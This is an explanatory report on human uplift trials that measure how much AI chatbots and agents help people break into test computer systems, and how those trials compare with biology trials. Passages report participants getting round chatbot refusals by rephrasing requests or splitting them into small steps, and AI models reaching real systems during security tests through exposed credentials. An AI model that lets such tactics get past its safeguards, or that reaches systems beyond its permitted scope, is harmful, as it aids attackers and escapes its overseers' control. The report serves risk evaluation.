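# Human Uplift Trials for Offensive Cyber Operations

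## What a hacking uplift trial measures

A human uplift trial is an experiment that estimates how much access to AI changes what people achieve on a task. One group of participants, the AI arm, works with an AI system, while the control arm works without it, usually with a web search engine instead. The difference between their results is the uplift. In a hacking uplift trial, the task is to break into a computer system that researchers set up for the trial, so nobody attacks a real organisation.

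In a hypothetical trial, researchers recruit 200 people with similar computing skills and give each of them eight hours to break into the same deliberately flawed server. They also give an AI chatbot to 100 of them, chosen at random. Of the 100 people with the chatbot, 30 break in, compared with 18 of the 100 without it. The uplift is 12 percentage points, the difference between 30% and 18%. The same result can be reported as a relative increase of two thirds, which sounds much larger.

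The random draw, or randomisation, makes the comparison fair. If participants chose for themselves, the more experienced ones might favour the AI, and the AI arm would then do better partly because of their experience. A random draw evens out such differences on average, but some can remain by chance. A confidence interval shows the resulting uncertainty by giving the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Here the 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 23.7 points. It excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant at the customary 5% level, meaning that if AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than one time in twenty. But the true uplift could still be anything from negligible to about twice the estimate.

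Most real studies are smaller than this invented one. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run human uplift studies or were running them in the summer of 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomised, with a median of 110 participants. If the invented trial had 110 participants and the same success rates, the interval would run from about −4 to 28 points, and the result would no longer be significant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims. The invented trial would need about 200 people in each arm to meet it.

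Paskov and colleagues define a human uplift study as one that measures how much access to AI, or its use, changes human performance compared with what would have happened otherwise. They call the name a misnomer because some studies find that AI does not help, so uplift can be zero or negative. Organisations also use the term differently. According to Kelly and colleagues, the UK government's AI Security Institute has tied uplift studies to harmful tasks and bad actors, while OpenAI has used "uplift" to mean one model's improvement over another, which involves no human participants.

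### The vocabulary of an intrusion

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program or its configuration that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. An exploit is the code or series of steps that takes advantage of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the program's maker does not yet know about, so called because the maker has had no days to fix it.

Attackers often need to reach a machine other than the one they first enter. An attacker who gets in as an ordinary user may need to gain the powers of an administrator (privilege escalation) and then move from that machine to others on the same network (lateral movement). The whole sequence, from studying the target to reaching the final goal, is called an attack chain.

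Organisations also pay for mock attacks. In a penetration test, specialists look for vulnerabilities within agreed limits and report what they find. A red team goes further and imitates a real adversary, while the blue team tries to detect and stop it. AI companies also use "red teaming" to mean probing an AI model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour.

### More attackers, or stronger ones

Governments and AI developers want hacking trials to show whether AI enables more people to carry out attacks, and whether it makes people who can already attack faster or more successful. AI can have either effect without the other.

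| Invented case | Novices who get in, without and with AI | Professionals who get in, without and with AI | Professionals' typical time, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI creates more attackers | 2% and 12% | 70% and 70% | 6 hours and 6 hours |
| AI creates stronger attackers | 2% and 2% | 70% and 80% | 6 hours and 3 hours |

A trial with equal numbers of novices and professionals that reported only the overall success rate would find an uplift of 5 points whether AI created more attackers or stronger ones, but the consequences would be quite different. If AI creates more attackers, then of every 1,000 novices who try, 100 more get in, and small organisations that relied on being uninteresting to professionals face a new threat. If AI creates stronger attackers, the number of capable people stays the same but each does more damage. If every attempt takes the typical time, a professional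 without AI makes 10 attempts in 60 hours and succeeds in 7, while a professional with AI makes 20 and succeeds in 16. Most of that gain comes from speed, which a trial that recorded only success rates would miss.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, includes both possibilities in its definition of cyber risk: "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and increasing the impact that offensive operations can achieve.

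### Why testing the model alone is not enough

Testing an AI model alone is much cheaper than recruiting a few hundred people. Developers do it constantly, often with capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are deliberately vulnerable systems where a solver proves success by finding a hidden string. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that the company's models' score on such challenges rose from 27% in August to 76% in November 2025.

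That is a large jump in what the models could do, but it doesn't measure uplift because the score has no control arm. If the people of interest could already solve the same challenges with a search engine and ordinary hacking tools, the model would add little except perhaps speed. The score also doesn't account for the user. A novice may ask for the wrong thing, or fail to notice that the AI is confidently pursuing a dead end. A professional may get decisive help from a model that fails the challenge on its own, because they can supply the one step it lacks. Red teaming of AI models involves people, but Paskov and colleagues note that it often lacks the controlled structure needed to estimate cause and effect.

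The case for human trials is weaker where an AI system can carry out an entire attack by itself. If a person only has to name the target, the system's own success rate is a reasonable first estimate of what that person could achieve with it. Researchers would still have to measure what the same person would have achieved without the system, and whether ordinary users can get it to carry out the attack.

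### Uplift in developers' safety frameworks

The large AI developers publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets (systems whose owners have taken some care to secure them) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model is Critical if, equipped with tools, it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a broad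 goal.

Neither definition compares people who have AI with people who don't, but the biological threshold in the same document does. A model is High under that threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards making known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A human uplift trial could test this fairly directly by giving the control arm 2021 tools. A trial would be indirect evidence at best for the cyber thresholds, because they concern what the model can automate.

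OpenAI's practice in 2026 fits this reading. In August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, was Critical. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach that level. The evidence came from benchmarks and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on a test of developing exploits from known vulnerabilities, and it built a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. *Path to Astra* mentions no trial with human participants. This evidence suits a threshold about what a model can do without people, but it doesn't show how many people could now carry out attacks that were previously beyond them. The definitions may also change. On 18 August, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its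 safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was rewriting the framework.

Uplift does appear in the cyber tiers of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026. At Tier 1, a model gives help equivalent to publicly available resources, or material technical help with known attack methods. At Tier 2, it provides "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The comparison with public resources is much like the one in a trial whose control arm has web search. But OpenAI defines the Tier 2 uplift by the same kinds of automation as in the High threshold, and trials usually randomise individuals, so a result would need some interpretation before it could be applied to a small criminal group.

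Other organisations use the word "uplift". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, advises companies to look for the bottlenecks in cyber operations where AI could give attackers meaningful uplift. A March 2025 Anthropic threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers models that could substantially uplift the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

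All such wording has a problem with the baseline. Kelly and colleagues point out that many thresholds leave unclear whether the people in the comparison already have AI. A new model may give a very large uplift over the tools of 2021 but a small one over last year's free chatbot. An expert in the study by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem: if researchers keep moving the baseline forward, each new model seems to add little, even when the total change over several years is large.

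### Three kinds of validity

If a trial reports an uplift of 12 points, how much that result means depends on its validity, which Paskov and colleagues divide into three kinds.

Construct validity is the extent to which what a study measures corresponds to what researchers want to know about. A trial may be meant to measure the ability to break into companies while its task is a puzzle on a single server with no staff, no monitoring and a guarantee that a way in exists. One interviewee, who was working on a cybersecurity study, named the realism of the lab environments as a big challenge: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Researchers also have to restrict the possible routes of attack in order to study anything at all, and another expert warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the rest. For example, a trial limited to flaws in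 websites does not measure whether AI helps people trick employees out of their passwords.

Internal validity concerns whether AI access caused the difference between the arms. The obvious threat in a hacking trial is that people in the control arm secretly use a chatbot, which would shrink the measured uplift. This is far easier than obtaining an experimental drug in a medical trial. Researchers can lend out restricted laptops, monitor use, or offer an amnesty afterwards so that participants admit to cheating and their data can be excluded. The AI itself may also change during the trial. The interviewee on the cybersecurity study described a model that could run code and install tools at first, but later refused more requests under the same name. If some participants get the permissive version and others the restrictive one, the AI arm has received two different treatments. If everyone gets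 the same change at the same time, the comparison between the arms may still be valid, but the result no longer describes any single model.

External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, settings and times. Researchers cannot recruit working criminals, so they use students or security professionals, who have different motives and face no risk of arrest. Results also depend on participants' skill with AI. One expert expected little uplift for a complete novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. So a trial that finds no uplift among such novices is weak evidence about novices a year later, even if the model has not changed.

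Steps that protect one kind of validity often damage another. Letting participants work for weeks at home, on their own computers, would resemble real hacking more closely than a supervised afternoon, but it would also give the control arm weeks to cheat. Kelly and colleagues add a fourth kind, statistical conclusion validity, which is whether the data are strong enough to support the claim. The wide interval in the invented trial of 200 people is a problem of this kind, and making the task more realistic would not narrow it.

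### From biology to hacking

Researchers first used uplift trials widely to study biological risk, and biology was still the most common subject among the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, at 6 of 16. Random assignment works the same way in hacking trials, but most of the practical design has to change. Participants attack a vulnerable machine or network instead of writing a plan or carrying out a laboratory procedure. Degrees and years of lab work are a reasonable guide to skill in biology, but many good hackers are self-taught, so researchers need another way to tell novices from experts. The endpoint, meaning the result that counts as success, can be control of a machine, which a computer can check immediately. Unlike people working in a biology lab, hackers may also face opponents, since a company's security staff may spot an intruder partway through and shut the intruder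 out.

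## The trials published from 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers published at least six studies that compare how people do on hacking tasks with and without AI. Two studies, one by Meta and one by the research organisation RAND, asked participants to carry out a whole attack chain. The others used training games or short attack tasks, or tested a single skill such as analysing compiled programs. The studies had between four and 157 participants each. In all six, people did the hacking themselves and AI only assisted them.

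### Four people with GPT-3.5

The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, ran the earliest of these experiments over a week in June 2023. Its Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) published the results in February 2024 in the report *Hacking with AI*. Three of the four participants had no coding experience, and the fourth had three years. They played two series of OverTheWire games, online exercises in which each level hides the password to the next. One series involved searching for files on a remote server, and the other extracting hidden information from websites. On each level, participants used either ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5, or Google Search and other web resources. The researchers recorded how long each level took and asked participants how hard they had found it.

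Four people are far too few for a useful estimate of uplift, so the experiment is valuable for the researchers' observations. ChatGPT saved time when a participant needed one specific command. It helped less with open-ended problems, and beginners struggled to catch its mistakes. It once answered a request to reverse an encoded string with 25 of the 30 characters in the right place, including those at both ends, so the error was easy to miss. One participant spent more than an hour on a wrong approach after a mistake like this. Some participants also thought ChatGPT was running their code when it was only predicting the output.

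ChatGPT often refused broad questions, such as how to gain administrator privileges, but answered narrower ones about a particular tool or file. Several participants learned to rephrase their questions, but a complete beginner would not know what to ask for.

### Meta's trial of Llama 3

A year later, Meta tested its model Llama 3 405B with 62 of its own employees. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) describe 31 of them as experts, with experience such as professional penetration testing, hacking competitions or certificates. They call the other 31 novices, but these novices had technical backgrounds, and Meta accepted only volunteers who could use a Linux terminal.

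Each participant spent an hour attacking one machine with a search engine but no language model. After a five-to-ten-minute break, they spent an hour attacking a second machine with a search engine and Llama. Both machines came from Hack The Box, a service that hosts vulnerable systems for practice, and most of its users rated them among the easier ones. Participants had to complete four phases: find which services the machine was running, identify a possible way in, use it to run commands as an ordinary user, and then gain administrator access. Meta supplied an unmoderated version of Llama in a chat window, so safeguards did not hinder people as they had with ChatGPT.

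The 31 novices each had four phases to complete in an hour with Llama and four in an hour without it. They completed 39 of 124 phases (31%) with Llama and 32 (26%) without it, an increase of 22%. No novice completed all four phases in either hour. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with Llama. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for novices and p = 0.75 for experts).

The main weakness of the trial is its fixed order. Every participant worked without Llama in the first hour and with it in the second, so the comparison mixes the effect of Llama with everything else that changed between the two hours. By the second hour, participants had practised on a similar machine and knew the setup, which could improve their results even without AI. Other changes could have made their results worse: some sessions ran late, which may have left people worrying about their next meeting,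 and one participant waited for Llama to finish its long answers so that the observers would have a complete record. The novices completed seven more phases in the second hour, but Llama's contribution would be zero if practice alone added seven phases, and 14 if tiredness and time pressure took away seven.

Meta randomised which machine each participant attacked first, which stops a difference in difficulty between the machines from looking like an effect of AI. It doesn't remove the effect of practice, because everyone used Llama second. If half the participants had used Llama in the first hour, practice would have helped both conditions about equally, but those participants might have carried over what Llama taught them into the hour without it. Using separate groups with and without Llama avoids both problems, but requires more participants for the same precision, because performance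 varies more between people than within one person from one hour to the next.

The scoring was more careful. Participants timed themselves and reported when they finished each phase, so they could exaggerate their progress or interpret the rules differently. One person might report having identified a way in based on a hunch, while another waited until they had found the actual flaw. The study lead therefore checked each participant's terminal history, which recorded the commands typed and their output, against stricter criteria. The first phase counted only if a network scan had revealed the relevant services, and the second only if the participant had found the correct flaw or password. For the last two, the history had to show a command running with the right level of access. The lead corrected the reported times and removed phases that did not qualify.

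Participants' own impressions were a poor measure of uplift. Most participants, 22 of the 31 novices and 17 of the 31 experts, said they had learned faster or more efficiently with Llama. But people whose times improved rated Llama only very slightly higher than the rest did, with correlations below 0.2.

### Single skills and short tasks

When hardly anyone finishes an attack, a trial has little to compare. Testing one component skill avoids this, because most participants make some progress.

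*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. Attackers use it to look for vulnerabilities and defenders use it to study malware. In 2024 and 2025, 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts each analysed two programs written for the study. They worked in a decompiler, a tool that turns compiled code into something closer to source code. For one of the two programs, chosen at random, they could also use a language model such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The order of the programs was also random, so practice did not systematically favour the AI condition, though it may have in Meta's trial.

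Participants explained in writing how someone could obtain the flag, and two researchers graded each explanation from 0 to 8. They gave identical marks to 82 of the 96 explanations. Basque and colleagues then divided each score by the minutes spent to get an "understanding rate". With AI, the novices' average rate rose 98%, from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute (rounded), a significant difference (p = 0.03). The experts' rate hardly changed.

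This is one of the clearest positive results for less skilled people, but it depends on an unusual measure, points per minute. Someone who earns two points in 20 minutes and gives up scores higher than someone who earns six points in 75 minutes. Up to three of the eight points were for naming standard algorithms in the program. Language models do this well, and correctly labelled 85% of the functions that contained such algorithms, compared with 66% for people. The novices had two years' experience of reverse engineering on average, so the result is weak evidence about beginners.

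Basque and colleagues also describe the assisted novices as matching the experts, because they found no significant difference between the two groups. With 24 people in each group, that is weak evidence that the novices had caught up.

*REx86* (2025) also studied reverse engineering, using a small language model adapted for the task. The 63 volunteers, undergraduates on a malware course at an American university, analysed a harmless imitation of malware. The researchers put more students in the AI groups than in the control group to get more survey answers about the AI. They mainly wanted to compare the adapted model with the original, so the study is better suited to choosing between models than to measuring uplift.

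In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues used a benchmark and a human study to examine uplift for script kiddies, unskilled attackers who rely on code written by others. For the benchmark, they divided eight attack tasks into steps and asked ten models for help with each step. The models rarely refused, even when they identified the danger in a separate test. For the human study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the eight tasks, either with code from mid-2025 language models or with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

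A second analysis, which combined separate estimates for the eight tasks, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a random participant with the code would outperform a random participant without it, where 50% would mean no difference. Che and colleagues attribute the inconclusive result to the small number of tasks, which is plausible because one or two tasks that happen to suit language models can considerably shift an average of eight.

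They also report that participants below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers when they had the code. Some of this gain may be regression to the mean. If researchers select people who did badly without AI, some of them will have had a bad day and would tend to do better on the next attempt anyway.

### RAND's randomised trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, half with access to AI and half without. Unlike Meta's trial, it compared separate groups, so the effect of practice could not be mistaken for an effect of AI. The AI group used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini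 2.5 Pro.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested novices and technical participants, on three attack chains of differing difficulty. Some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity. Participants had eight hours, and the tasks involved operating in networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

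On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Aguirre and colleagues describe the estimates for completing whole chains as generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference was not significant either.

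The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants fits the reverse-engineering study, where AI helped the less skilled more. But the gap is even less certain than the estimate for either group, because it combines the errors in both, and neither estimate is precise. Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence limited.

Half of the AI arm met refusals, and 40% of those people (a fifth of the arm, or about 16 people) needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the uplift from commercial chatbots with their safeguards in place. This is the right measure of what these products add for a would-be criminal, provided that participants tried as hard to get round the refusals as a criminal would. The result probably understates what the same models could contribute without safeguards.

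It is hard to tell from such data how much the refusals mattered. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who did not would be misleading, because people who got further into an attack probably asked more suspicious questions. A third arm with safeguards removed would measure the effect more reliably. Che and colleagues also found that requests for small steps rarely triggered refusals, which suggests that refusals depend on how people ask. If so, safeguards may hinder novices most, since they are the least able to break an attack into innocent-looking pieces.

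The trial used five models. If RAND had spread them evenly, each would have had about 16 users across all skill levels, too few to tell one model from another. The 18 points are best read as an average for the leading chatbots of August 2025.

### Human studies without a fair comparison

Other studies observed people hacking with AI but had no comparable group working without it. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 of the 95 entrants in a 24-hour CTF competition at a university. All 41 could use the researchers' AI assistant. The other 54 cannot serve as a control group because entrants chose whether to join the study.

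Tang and colleagues analysed 2,299 chat messages, which help explain why a capable model may produce little uplift. Less skilled participants gave the assistant too little context and often repeated a question in the hope of a better answer. More skilled participants supplied technical detail and got better results. But some people with little or no hacking knowledge used the assistant to learn what they needed, then solved challenges they could not otherwise have solved.

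The study also found that people with little hacking expertise but plenty of AI expertise achieved competitive scores. Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by the number of security challenges people said they had already solved with AI, so those rated as AI experts already had experience with such challenges. The finding therefore does not establish that skill with AI can replace skill at hacking.

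Hack The Box ran a much larger competition, NeuroGrid, which lasted three days and had 36 challenges. MSP Channel's *AI vs. human* reports that 120 teams used AI agents and 958 were human-only, and that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high. Hack The Box did not assign teams at random, so this gap does not measure uplift. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones, which conflicts with the idea that AI mainly helps the less skilled. Perhaps expertise matters more when using agents than when using chatbots, but differences between the teams that chose AI and those that did not could produce the same pattern.

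The smallest study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), had one participant, an undergraduate at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria who was also one of its two authors. The student had six years' vocational experience of running computer systems but had never hacked. The student learned to use an AI agent framework over almost a year and then attempted five challenges from a national competition. The comparison group was 29 people who had tried the same challenges and reported their own times.

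The case cannot show uplift, because nobody knows how the student would have done without AI after a year of practice. Most of the 29 also had some experience using AI in their work, so they were not an AI-free baseline. Schachner and Wachter sensibly ran no significance tests. They contribute a detailed account of how someone starts out. The framework gave the student an overview and a structure to follow, but raised problems of trust and dependence.

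### Uplift without participants

Like OpenAI, some researchers use the word "uplift" for results that involve no human participants. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* applies it both to Meta's human trial and to tests in which AI agents attacked a machine autonomously. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "volume uplift" as the number of attackers with AI times the attempts each makes, divided by the same product without AI. For example, if 100 attackers would each make 10 attempts a year without AI, and 150 would each make 20 with it, the volume uplift would be 3. A risk model produces these figures, and a human trial could supply some of its inputs.

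Labels for task difficulty can cause similar confusion. AISI, which commissioned RAND's trial, grades some of its cyber tasks as "technical non-expert", but the model attempts these tasks alone. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares autonomous agents with people on the reverse-engineering measure that Basque and colleagues used, so it doesn't show how much a person gains by using an agent.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

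The non-significant results from Meta and RAND are compatible with AI having no effect, but they may be just as compatible with a large effect, so they don't show that AI gave no uplift.

Suppose a trial has 40 novices in each arm, and 8 succeed without AI and 15 with it. The uplift is 17.5 points, close to RAND's figure for novices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 37 points. The result is not statistically significant, yet AI may have almost tripled the success rate, from 20% to 57%. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of a significant result only if AI raises the success rate from 20% to about 48% or more. Having the same chance of detecting a rise of 18 points would take about 96 novices in each arm.

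Wan and colleagues call the uplift from Llama negligible. This conflicts with their warning that their design could detect only large effects, and that they cannot tell whether the observed differences came from Llama, chance or bias. Given these limits, their results do not show that the uplift was negligible.

Results on the harder RAND chains are more informative, though they also show no significant uplift. Almost everyone in the AI arm failed, which rules out a large increase in completed attacks among similar people using the same chatbots, but a small increase is still possible. Even if none of 78 people with AI had finished, a true success rate of nearly 4% would remain plausible, and at that rate almost 40 of every 1,000 people who tried would succeed. The failure of most people in both arms to finish also doesn't show that AI was useless for the steps they did complete.

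Less skilled participants did better with AI in Meta's trial, in RAND's, in the reverse-engineering study and in the tests with script-kiddie tasks, and the last two gave at least one significant result. These results can't simply be averaged, because one is a count of phases and another is a rate of understanding, and practice may explain the improvement in Meta's trial. Still, they make some uplift on simple tasks and early steps more likely than none. The evidence on experts is thinner. Meta's trial and the reverse-engineering study both found little change, but with 31 and 24 experts they could have missed a moderate benefit.

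The models in these trials are now old. The Atlantic Council's experiment used a 2023 chatbot that could not run code. Meta's model and the best-known models in the reverse-engineering study date from 2024, and the newest model in RAND's trial came out in August 2025. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level CTF tasks before April 2025, whereas Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview now succeeds on 73% of them. When RAND retested the challenges from its human trial with an agent built on models available in April 2026, the agent solved each one in under an hour. By the time RAND published its results in May, the failures on the harder chains therefore no longer reflected what AI could do.

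The table compares the five studies that bear most directly on uplift.

| Study | Participants | AI and comparison | Tasks and time | Main results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFRLab | 4, three with no coding experience | GPT-3.5 or web search, by level | Two series of hacking games over a week | Faster on simple commands, but errors misled beginners | Far too small to estimate uplift |
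| Wan and colleagues | 31 technical non-experts, 31 experts | Llama 3 405B and web search, after web search alone | Two easy machines, one hour each | Non-experts completed 22% more phases and experts 6% fewer; neither significant | AI always came second |
| Basque and colleagues | 24 novices, 24 experts | GPT-4o and similar models, on one of two programs at random | Reverse engineering, a little over an hour per program on average | Novices' understanding rate up 98%; no significant change for experts | Measured understanding per minute, not successful attacks |
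| Che and colleagues | 38 novices | Code from mid-2025 models, or internet only | Eight short attack tasks | 0.88 more steps with AI; combined result across tasks not significant | Few people and few tasks |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical participants | Five chatbots from 2025, or no AI | Three attack chains, eight hours | Easiest chain: up 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants; whole-chain uplift generally not significant | Too small for moderate effects; hardly anyone finished the harder chains |

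## Why hacking success is easier to verify than biological success

Hacking success is easier to verify because participants can carry out the real task on a copy of a system. Researchers build a vulnerable system, cut it off from the internet, let participants attack it and delete it afterwards. An attacker who takes control of a machine leaves traces that a program can find in seconds, such as a new administrator account. When Meta's participants misjudged their own progress, the study lead could correct them using a log of the commands they had typed. If anyone doubts a result, researchers can rerun the logged commands on a fresh copy to see whether the attack still works.

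The isolation can fail, particularly when AI agents carry out the attacks. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Better network design can fix this, but biologists have no equivalent fix, because a dangerous virus made for an experiment can do real harm.

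*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws a similar contrast for AI research in general. Checking a candidate solution in mathematics or program search takes almost no resources, while each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. In this respect, hacking is much closer to program search than to biomedicine.

### What biology trials measure instead

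Biologists can't let volunteers make a pathogen to see whether they succeed, so they instead measure answers to test questions, written plans that experts grade, or laboratory work with harmless materials. The result can depend heavily on which measure they choose.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate on questions and computer-based problems than novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory with many of the same models and found no significant uplift. The participants and designs also differed, so the endpoints may not explain the whole gap. Still, a multiple-choice answer is at least as easy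 to check as a break-in, so ease of checking alone doesn't make an endpoint a good one.

The laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Each could spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory, compared with eight hours in RAND's hacking trial. The three core tasks resembled the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling two pieces of DNA called plasmids, and producing a virus.

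Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) completed all three, as did five in the control arm (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, so the trial had far too few successes for a precise comparison. The data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. The AI arm was ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked, and 69% of its participants completed the cell task, compared with 55% of the control arm (p = 0.059).

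The measurements were careful. Instruments counted living cells and read DNA sequences, and assessors did not know which arm the samples came from. It is less clear what the results represent. The virus was harmless, and participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory where they did not have to obtain materials or set anything up. For safety, the researchers also kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so nobody carried the product of one step into the next. The endpoints could therefore represent skill at separate techniques, but not the ability to make a virus from start to finish, let alone a dangerous one.

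The researchers also had to decide how much virus counted as success. After the laboratory work ended, but before they knew which arm each participant had been in, they lowered the threshold to a fifth of the original because participants had received only small volumes of DNA. The new threshold matched what staff could achieve. The correction was reasonable, but hacking trials seldom need one because an intruder either has administrator privileges or doesn't.

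Finding out where people failed took much longer. Hong and colleagues had credited 56 people in the AI arm with requesting the right DNA fragments for the plasmid task, but only 12 produced the right plasmids, which suggested that most failed at the hands-on work. More than a year later, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on step could have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%. Nobody can tell whether the others would have failed at the hands-on work anyway. Bad advice from the models may explain some of the failures. The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested no longer made several of these mistakes, so the trial is weak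 evidence about current AI. In a hacking trial, the log would have shown immediately which commands each person ran.

Realism is also more expensive in biology, and sometimes impossible. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe a pilot in which ten volunteers employed by Los Alamos National Laboratory had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless precursor of insulin. A mass spectrometer then confirmed whether they had succeeded. From this experience, Romero-Severson and colleagues rank safety as the most important quality of a test task, ahead of its resemblance to a real threat. The two conflict in biology because more realistic tasks are usually more dangerous. On an isolated network, more realism mostly takes money and effort. The 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team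 of four more than a year, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate what AI does outside the laboratory.

### Flags, system checks, exploits and reports

Evidence of a successful hack ranges from a secret string, which a program can check without human judgement, to a written report that only an expert can assess.

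A researcher sets a flag by putting a long random string in a file that only an administrator can open, and a program compares the string with what the participant submits. Nobody will guess such a string, but some tasks ask for a short answer that can be guessed. If participants have three tries to name which of 20 machines stores the payroll, someone who has found nothing has a 15% chance of being right. If 5% of the control arm and 20% of the AI arm find the machine and everyone else guesses, the recorded success rates are about 19% and 32%, so a true uplift of 15 percentage points is measured as just under 13.

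A flag also shows only that a participant has the string, which may have come from another participant or a published solution. Researchers can detect sharing by giving each participant a different flag, but they can't do this with fixed questions. A few participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found questions from two public test sets online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the sets early.

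Attackers can also reach a genuine flag by a route that makes the task easier than its designers intended. This happened on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with no planted way in. The goal was to recover the administrator's password hash, the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password. The system produces this flag itself, and evaluators can check it without predicting the route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models make their traffic appear to come from inside the network and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

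The models did take over the network, and real companies misconfigure routers too, but the result doesn't show that the models could have broken in through the outer machines. In a human trial, a shortcut like this could distort the measured uplift in either direction. If AI helped people notice the shortcut, the uplift would partly measure their ability to find that one mistake. If the shortcut was so obvious that everyone used it, AI would seem to add little.

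When the goal is to change a system rather than read a secret, a program can check the target directly, for example by looking for a new administrator account or an altered file. Such a check covers only the conditions its designers included. A participant who gains full control without creating an account would fail a check that looks for accounts. An account left over from an earlier session would wrongly count as a success for the next participant. People with full control of a machine can also alter its records, including those the check relies on. Researchers can prevent most of these errors by resetting the machine before every session and storing the logs elsewhere.

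When participants look for flaws that nobody planted, the researcher may have no flag or expected change to check for. Participants can instead hand over a working exploit, which the researcher runs against a fresh copy of the system. This is better evidence than a flag in one respect, because it shows how the attack works. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular, an AI security company, is reporting them to the affected parties and has withheld the technical details because some of the flaws may still be present. Withholding the details is responsible, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the check.

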